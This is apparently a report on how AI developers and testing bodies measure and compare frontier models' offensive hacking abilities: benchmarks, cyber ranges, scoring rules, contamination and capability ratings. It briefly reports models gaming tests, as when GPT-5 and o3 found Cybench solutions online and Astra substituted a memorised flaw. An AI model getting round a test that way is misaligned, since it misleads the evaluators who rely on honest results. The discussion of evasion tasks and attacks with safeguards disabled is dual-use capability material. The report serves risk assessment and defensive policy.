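They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected other stages, such as evading detection and keeping access to a system after breaking in. OpenAI's tests for Astra have the same emphasis. All six automated tests involve finding flaws, exploiting them or analysing programs. Only Irregular, a security company that OpenAI worked with, reported a separate result for evasion. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at evasion tasks, compared with 51% for its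 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that considered evasion the main bottleneck would have seen almost no progress between the two models, although Sol was rated High and Astra Critical.

### What each kind of test can show

The Frontier Model Forum describes five main kinds of cyber test.

| Kind of test | What happens | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise | The model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text | Whether the model can complete a specific hacking task | The model knows its exact goal, and may have seen a published solution |
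| Cyber range | The model works through a simulated network | Whether it can plan and connect many steps | There are often no defenders |
| Benchmark | The model answers fixed questions or does fixed tasks | How models compare on the same items | Models may have seen the answers, or may all score near the maximum |
| Expert red-teaming | Security specialists probe the model freely | Abilities that the designers of a fixed test did not expect | Results depend on the specialists and are hard to reproduce |
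| Controlled trial | One group of people works with the model and another without it | How much the model adds to human ability | Results depend on who takes part and what the other group may use |

These tests measure different abilities. A model may know enough about security to do well on a multiple-choice benchmark but be unable to carry out an attack. A model that completes every task in a capture-the-flag exercise may still lose track of a longer operation in a cyber range.

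Only the controlled trial directly measures uplift, which is how much a model would help a person. The Forum says almost all current thresholds are about uplift, but its list of public examples includes only two evaluations from 2024 and 2025 with such a trial, both by Meta. Other developers therefore have to infer uplift from what the model can do by itself. This is less of a problem for OpenAI's Critical level, which is about what a model can do alone, than for Microsoft's levels, which are about attackers of different skill.

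The same list shows how much developers' choice of tests varies. For 2025 reports, it records only capture-the-flag exercises for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and only a benchmark for Meta's Code World Model. Anthropic used both capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

Sorting the Forum's list of public benchmarks by developer shows where the few overlaps are:

| Developer | Benchmarks cited |
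|---|---|
| Amazon | CTIBench, Cybench, CyberMetric, SECURE |
| Anthropic | Cybench, CyberGym, SWE-bench Verified |
| Google DeepMind | SWE-bench Verified |
| Meta | Cybench, CyberSecEval 4 |
| Microsoft | SecBench |
| OpenAI | CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified |

Among the six companies, only six of the 15 possible pairs have a benchmark in common. Three of those pairs share only SWE-bench Verified, which isn't a hacking test. The other three, among Amazon, Anthropic and Meta, share Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks.

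The list, which the Forum published in February 2026, is also going out of date. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench, its only hacking benchmark on the list, and none of the four public benchmarks it used for Astra appears there. Benchmarks with similar names can also test different things. Microsoft's SecBench tests knowledge of security, while OpenAI's SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in the part of a browser that runs JavaScript.

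### Bringing out a model's full ability

A test result depends on the time, tools and permissions testers give the model. For its most demanding tests of Astra, OpenAI used its coding software, Codex, at the "Ultra" level of reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 additional agents working on parts of the problem. Astra needed 29 hours to succeed in one test, so a developer that stopped the test after a day would have recorded a failure.

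Safeguards affect test results even more. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be exploited. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. For tasks that imitate an attack to test a system's defences, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. When OpenAI announced the Critical rating, it charted Astra's results with Daybreak Blue access. A developer that tested only the version most customers get would have measured the safeguards more than the model's ability.

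OpenAI applied the same principle to another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company built this model on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to do better at specialised security tasks and refuse fewer of them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that it completed 95% of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% even with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI still rated both models High, so readers can't tell from the rating how much help a user will get.

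Safety precautions can also lower a score. After the Hugging Face incident, which involved the ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI ran a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software. These restrictions make the test safer and cheating harder, but a real attacker wouldn't face them. Developers that weigh this trade-off differently will get different results from the same benchmark.

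### Counting successes

Developers can also count the same attempts in different ways. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a set every time it tries. It will score about 20% if testers count single attempts, but about 67% if they give it five attempts at each task and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges. The model solved 12 of them (24%) at least once, but succeeded in only 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%).

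| Difficulty | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Strawman (a basic check) | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 6 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 0 of 12 |

These scores are now only of historical interest because the model is several generations old. The challenges were new, so the model could not have learned the solutions from the internet.

OpenAI's own benchmarks use different scoring rules. For SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports both single attempts and the best of four. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit and combines the progress from five attempts. ExploitGym gives no partial credit. A model that repeatedly gets most of the way to a working exploit would therefore do fairly well on ExploitBench and score zero on ExploitGym.

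A benchmark's scoring can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI found that the public scoring program for SEC-bench Pro could not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered, so it added an AI agent to check. After publishing ExploitBench results for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also changed that benchmark's scoring, which raised scores slightly. OpenAI had good reasons for both changes, but an outsider can't safely compare the new scores with older ones from another developer.

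### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, so a high score may come from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different historical flaw from memory. ExploitGym would not have counted this as a success, because it requires the model to use the intended flaw.

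OpenAI responded by building a private version with 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. This is better evidence of skill than the perfect score on the original. But other developers can't reproduce the results while the test is private, and once OpenAI publishes it, later models may learn the answers.

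A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI retired both tests it had used to assess High, CVE-Bench and a set of internal capture-the-flag tasks, because they were saturated. As a result, its High and Critical ratings come from different sets of tests. Some of the new tests are already close to saturation. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench and solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench within four attempts, compared with 68.7% of SRE-Bench for GPT-5.6 Sol.

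Sandbox Bench, another new internal test, has more room to measure further improvement. Its 22 challenges involve software similar to what OpenAI uses in its own systems. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

### Grading the difficulty of the tests

A score of 60% means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were. Organisers of hacking competitions can measure difficulty by counting how many teams solve a task or timing the fastest team, but this requires a competition for every new task, and some competitions attract stronger teams than others. The alternative is to have experts label tasks easy or hard, but they may not mean the same thing by those words.

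Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, has tried to give such judgements a common structure. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* presents a score from 0 to 10 for the difficulty of finding and exploiting a flaw. An evaluator who knows the solution answers 11 questions in four groups:

- **Code analysis:** how much code there is, and how hard it is to read and understand
- **Vulnerability discovery:** how complicated the flaw is, and how widely its parts are spread through the software
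- **Exploit development:** how difficult it is to turn the flaw into a working attack
- **Expert knowledge:** how much specialised knowledge the task needs, for example in cryptography

A formula combines the four group scores into a total close to the highest of them, so a task with one very hard part counts as hard even if the rest is simple. Irregular borrowed the boundaries of the CVSS severity bands but named its bands Easy, Medium, Hard and Expert. SOLVE measures difficulty rather than severity, so a flaw that lets anyone take over a server with one simple command could be Critical under CVSS and Easy under SOLVE.

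To check the scores, Irregular applied SOLVE to 16 tasks from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with more than 2,000 registered teams. The SOLVE scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each task and 72% of the variation in the fastest solving time, both on a logarithmic scale. That is a good result, given that those two measures accounted for only 88% of the variation in each other.

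But 16 tasks from one competition are a small sample, and the check compared SOLVE scores with competition results without comparing scores from different evaluators. Irregular acknowledges that the criteria are subjective and that experts may disagree. Research on CVSS has shown that such disagreements can be large even when everyone answers the same structured questions.

SOLVE requires the evaluator to know the solution, so it also can't grade a search for undiscovered flaws, the central ability in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite does test this ability, by giving models real software and devices with no planted flaws. It sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the percentages show the share of challenges each model solved.

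| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success rates did not consistently fall as the labelled difficulty rose. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. This suggests that the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, although chance may explain some of the pattern, and the Elite level had only seven challenges. It would be unwise to define a capability tier as "can solve Hard challenges" on this evidence. Irregular had already warned in its SOLVE article that what is difficult for people may not be difficult for AI.

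### Scoring a whole operation

Most attacks involve more than finding and exploiting a flaw, so Irregular later extended its SOLVE method to complete operations. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that leading AI companies had used SOLVE for 18 months. The extended version adds scores for gathering information, avoiding detection, deceiving people and planning. Evaluators divide the operation into steps and score each step for every ability except planning, which they score once for the whole operation.

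The five ability scores for a step, c₁ to c₅, combine as follows:

Step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

The hardest ability dominates. If exploit development scores 3.0, avoiding detection 1.9 and everything else 0, the step scores 3.2. If both score 3.0, it scores 3.7. The formula for an operation with n steps is similar:

Operation score = planning score / 5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

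Here s₁ to sₙ are the step scores. Irregular's example exercise imitates APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest of its ten steps scores 3.4, so every step is Easy on its own. The planning score of 4.2 adds 0.84 points, and the whole operation scores 5.4, which is Medium.

The total depends partly on how an evaluator divides the operation. Five steps that each score 3.0 give 4.6 before the planning score, while ten such steps give 5.3. Two evaluators who gave every step the same score could therefore disagree if they divided the attack differently. The difference would be smaller if the evaluator with ten steps scored each one lower, which might be reasonable for shorter steps.

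Irregular tries to reduce this kind of disagreement with reference tables that describe what each score means, and requires a colleague to review the scores before it uses a new test. It also recommends publishing the score for each step, because two operations with the same total can require very different skills. For a similar reason, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the answers behind it.

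### Deciding that Astra was Critical

In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports that Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber ability, but doesn't state what score on any cyber test would have been enough for a Critical rating. In the biology section, OpenAI does set "indicative" thresholds for some tests, after surveying 14 outside experts.

The evidence closest to OpenAI's definition comes from tests that its own security experts supervised. The experts gave Astra the source code of widely used, well-protected software and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They could intervene for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. This restriction matters because people usually guide AI models in security research, which makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed.

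Astra compromised a browser after 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

The zero-day condition for Critical requires success against "many" systems, but OpenAI describes success against only two targets in its expert-led tests. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it thinks Astra met this condition or the alternative one, although its summary of the rating resembles the zero-day condition.

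Irregular's results make the judgement harder. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one browser test, the testers had switched off an important protection, so the attack alone would not have compromised a normal installation.

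Irregular and OpenAI may both be right, because they tested different targets under different conditions. Irregular gave the model no access to the public internet. They may also mean different things by "hardened". A developer that relied mainly on Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra at High, while one that gave more weight to OpenAI's expert-led tests could have chosen Critical.

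The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several tests because a single one is unlikely to be conclusive, but concedes that nobody yet knows what combination of evidence is enough to determine a rating. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* doesn't explain how OpenAI weighed its own evidence.

### The internal decision and the public statement

OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough to release a Critical model. Staff wrote an internal report on them, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The system card summarises the report but omits details that could help attackers.

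A committee of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI can also require delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not name the models or link the requests to cyber ability. Another company could give this power to its chief executive or an outside body, so the same evidence might delay one company's model and not another's.

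Developers also choose when to make a public statement and how to word it. OpenAI published its August warning about Astra one day after deciding that it could not rule out Critical ability, while testing continued. It confirmed the rating more than three weeks later. eSecurity Planet, citing Axios, described the August decision as a delay after Astra had "reached" Critical hacking ability, though OpenAI had at that point decided only that it could not rule this out.

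OpenAI also withheld the names and configurations of the software that Astra had compromised, because users might not yet have a fix. This protects users but prevents outsiders from checking whether the targets were really hardened or critical.

OpenAI's later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is somewhat clearer about which evidence counts. Its contents list separates the tests that informed the assessment of Critical cyber ability from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which results the company considered relevant to the rating.

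### Cyber ratings declared in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's ratings are the easiest to list because the company assigns named levels to its models. It took its first step towards a High rating in December 2025, when it began planning, as a precaution, as though new models could reach that level (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). Its most recent Critical rating in the table is for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security testing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model this rating and initially limited access to selected security customers.

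| Date | Model | What the developer declared | Evidence | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | Cannot carry out full attacks or significantly help with high-impact ones | Solved 12 of 50 challenges | No |
| December 2025 | Future OpenAI models | Might be High | A planning assumption | Yes |
| February 2026 | First OpenAI model at High | "Treated as" High | OpenAI's tests for High were internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench | Unclear |
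| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Tests of cyber ability | No |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High, below Critical | A specialised version of GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out | Early tests and expert assessments | Yes |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Benchmarks, and expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | No |
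| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | A version of Astra; OpenAI reported 948 Linux exploits | No |

The phrase "treated as" in the February entry could mean that OpenAI had found that the model had High ability, or that it applied the rating only as a precaution. If the rating was precautionary, the model may have been less capable than the label suggests, and anyone who uses these dates to measure progress may underestimate the improvement from High to Critical in about seven months.

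Google DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini 2.0 Flash is worded similarly to the company's cyber threshold, but it describes what the model could not do and doesn't place the model on a scale. The model might have been just below OpenAI's High threshold or far below it.

Anthropic's main policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, so Anthropic has no level to declare under it for the Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models that came out later. Readers have to use test results to compare those models' hacking ability with Astra's.

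## The same tests run on several developers' models

Finding out whether Claude Mythos is better at hacking than Astra requires giving both models the same test. Two government bodies run such comparisons: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the cyber ability of AI models since 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. A few companies and non-profits also publish comparisons.

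### What an outside tester can hold constant

One of AISI's tests is a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Every model starts with access to the same network, has the same goal, and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. AISI usually gives each model ten attempts and counts the steps it completes. Because AISI sets these conditions, developers can't give their own models an easier target or more tokens.

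A tester can also control internet access, which can affect scores. When CAISI examined records of models attempting the 40 Cybench tasks, it discovered that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found solutions online in three cases and o3 in one. Counting these as successes would overstate both models' abilities.

Safeguards are harder to equalise. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with closed US models. According to CAISI (2026), the US models ran without their system-level safeguards, to reduce refusals. Kimi K3 still had its own safeguards, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Testing a closed model without its system-level safeguards requires the developer's cooperation, because the model is available only through the developer's own service.

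Identical tools can also favour one model over another. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares closed models with ones that anyone can download. AISI says it did not tune its set-up for the downloadable models and probably underestimated them slightly.

Models given the same token budget can also cost different amounts to run. AISI found that a full run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times. The extra attempts would help if the model fails by bad luck, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

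Finally, outside testers can compare only the models they can access. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

### The Last Ones

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

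AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. It did not make a stronger claim because the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system. But it got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

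In May, AISI tested a version of the same model saved later in its training. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Kimi K3 completed it once in July, after four closed models had done so.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about a model's true success rate, so the last column of the table gives each model's 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts.

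| Model | Runs completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The increase from three completed runs to six is weak evidence by itself that the newer Mythos was better, because if two equally capable models completed nine of 20 runs between them, their totals would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that it was better. A rating for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have to specify the version.

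The average number of steps is more informative because it counts partial progress. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, well below the 28.5 for the most capable US models. It averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, even though Kimi K3 had completed the range and Opus 4.6 had not.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted way in.

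AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved the cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never solved it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
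| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its typical run took almost three times as long. Some headlines reported that it had broken in within about five hours, which was true only of the fastest run.

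The models had their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI then launched it with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests.

The network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI watched for intruders and responded to them. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search through but also fewer ways in.

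AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range that let the models reach more of the internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers them to have effectively started with a foothold. The next version of the range will have separate tests for starting from outside and starting with a foothold.

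If the mistake gave all three models the same head start, it doesn't explain why the two Astra models succeeded and Sol failed. But it does mean the test can't show that Astra would have broken in from outside. AISI also says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so success rate on it can't separate the best models, though time and cost still do. Models solved the range the first time AISI used it, although the institute had expected it to remain difficult for some time. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years are now saturated in months. If a capability tier depended on passing one particular range, the range would have to be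 replaced about as often as developers release models.

### Zero Energy and OpenAI's Critical rating

AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. On this reading, the models met one of the two conditions in OpenAI's definition, which is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI's experts had designed the network to be secure, and it contained no planted route. AISI gave the models an objective and no further guidance. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do in its earlier ranges.

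This adds a third target to the two in OpenAI's own expert-led tests. It doesn't necessarily contradict Irregular's finding of no success against fully hardened targets, because AISI's target was a whole network, while Irregular's included individual products such as browsers and phones.

Even with AISI's support, people can't yet use the Critical rating to compare developers, because the test has been run only on OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other developers' models, but until it does, nobody knows whether Claude Mythos or Gemini 4 would also solve Zero Energy.

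Even if they did, other developers' definitions might require different evidence. Microsoft's Critical level depends on how much a model helps attackers of different skill levels, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Meta's example of a well-protected network has every security update installed, which was not true of Zero Energy. The same 12 successful runs could therefore be enough to justify OpenAI's rating but not to decide Microsoft's or Meta's.

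OpenAI's definition also does not specify how reliable or cheap an attack must be. If another model solved Zero Energy in two of 12 runs, at a cost of $5,000 each, it would have shown the same ability as Astra, only less reliably and at a higher price. OpenAI had also announced both ratings before AISI published its results, so AISI was checking a known rating against its own evidence, which is easier than choosing a level without knowing the developer's choice.

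### CAISI's common scale

CAISI tries to compare models that have taken different tests. It combines results from several benchmarks using a method inspired by item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time, so a model that solves a few hard tasks can score higher than one that solves many easy ones.

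On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds for model A / odds for model B = 10^((score A − score B) / 400)

For example, if model B has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1. A model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. One that scores 800 points higher has odds of 100 to 1, or a 99% chance.

A scale like this could in principle cover every developer's models. CAISI reports the uncertainty in each score as a 95% confidence interval. Kimi K3's interval is wider than the others because its score comes from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. In its earlier assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote that the model "probably" had the highest cyber ability of any open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download.

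Giving each model a single score, however, assumes that one underlying ability explains its results. A model that is excellent at exploiting browser flaws but poor at navigating a large network could get the same score as a model that is moderately good at both. CVSS scores have the same problem. CAISI partly avoids it by also publishing results for individual benchmarks.

The apparent gap between models depends on how their results are summarized. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but those scores include partial credit. If only complete attacks counted, Kimi K3 would have scored zero, because it never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 tasks on average.

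Astra's later perfect score on ExploitBench is not directly comparable with these figures, because OpenAI had changed the scoring.

### Scales based on human time

Another common yardstick is how long a task would take a human expert. Testers estimate this time for each task, then find the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. The length of those tasks is the model's time horizon. For example, if a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, and less often on longer ones, its 80% time horizon is two hours.

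AISI uses this method for what it calls narrow cyber tasks, which each test a particular skill. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow to almost three times its length at the first rate and almost six times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. METR's estimate for software tasks, a doubling every 4.2 months, is close to AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks.

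Hours mean the same to every developer, and they are easier to picture than 400 points on a statistical scale. But somebody has to estimate how long an expert would take, and experts may disagree about that as they do about severity. And a task that is slow for a person, such as reading a million lines of code, may be quick for a model.

The result depends on the token budget as well. AISI's estimate limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens to solve Zero Energy, about 29 times as many. A horizon measured under that limit may be a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve with a few hundred dollars. The method also needs tasks that the best models still fail. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test environment by May, which made forecasts uncertain.

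AISI also sorts its narrow tasks by the experience a person would typically need. The 70 tasks in its July comparison consist of:

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

These levels come closer than most tests to Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds, which mention the attacker's skill. But solving expert tasks without help is different from enabling a beginner to perform like an expert. There are also only eight expert tasks, so each one changes the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

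### How far open-weight models lag behind

Several organisations express differences between models in months. They find the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a given open-weight model and count the months between the two release dates. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its users, so this lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

*Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. In May, Epoch AI found a smaller lag on its general index of AI ability, averaging four months since January 2026. In July, AISI estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, with different results for its two kinds of test.

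| Model | Lag on AISI's narrow tasks | Lag on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months |

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck on a range lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but that figure covers general ability as well as cyber.

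The lag between open and closed models can shrink in months even if the gap in ability doesn't. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks half as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the same is true of a model only 4.7 months behind. AISI found that the lag was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. Closed models were also improving faster, so open models may not have caught up much in ability, though defenders still have less time.

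### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, a US consultancy that does defence and cybersecurity work for the government, has tried to rank models by a single score. For Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), it tested 18 American and Chinese models as attackers and combined two results, each worth half:

Cyber Weapon Index = (Vulnerability Research Score + Kill Chain Attainment Score) / 2

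The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in programs without seeing their source code. An easy test uses planted flaws in a small piece of code, and a difficult one requires finding unknown flaws in a much larger piece. The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how many of seven stages of an intrusion a model completes on a live test network, with and without login credentials. Booz Allen takes the scores from the network's logs, so a model can't earn points by falsely claiming success.

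In the first edition, Claude Mythos ranked first with 74 for vulnerability research and 86 for intrusion, which gives an index of 80. Booz Allen has since published an addendum with newer models and revised rankings. These replace the original rankings where the two differ, so the first edition doesn't show which model leads now.

The equal weights are a choice, and they can hide large differences between models. A model that scores 90 for research and 30 for intrusion would have an index of 60, as would a model that scores 60 for both. The first might be more useful to a government that wants new zero-days, and the second to a criminal who wants to break into a company's network.

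The line for full autonomy is also unclear. Booz Allen says only one of the 18 models could carry out the whole intrusion, yet four gained full control of the network. Some of the four may have succeeded only when they started with login credentials. Anyone using the index to define a tier would have to decide which of these conditions counts as full autonomy.

Booz Allen's more important argument is that rating models alone "materially understates the risk". It says people should rate the whole system, meaning the model, its tools and the software that lets it act, and also how much it can do without human approval. Other evidence supports this, since AISI expects better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance to improve on its Zero Energy results.

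But a system rating is hard to use for a developer's threshold, because a company deciding whether to release a model can't know what tools other people will build for it next year. Rating each combination of model and tools could also give one model dozens of ratings, and the highest would keep changing after release. Such ratings would be more useful to defenders who want to know what attackers can do today. Booz Allen also uses its results to argue that the United States should speed up its own offensive and defensive AI work, which is the kind of work Booz Allen does for the government.

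### Do the yardsticks rank models alike?

The yardsticks mostly agree when one model is much better than another, but they disagree about the size of the gap. Zero Energy and Irregular's tests both put GPT-6 Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
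| Irregular, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's figures here come from its shorter exercises, each of which tests a single skill. Sol could do most of them but could not put together a complete attack on a hardened network. A tier boundary based on the shorter exercises might put the two models in the same tier, while one based on Zero Energy would separate them.

When models are closer in ability, their ranking can change from test to test. In AISI results that gentic.news reported in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but Mythos completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Neither difference is large enough to show which model was better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who used GPT-5.5's similar results on several benchmarks to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger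 of Mythos.

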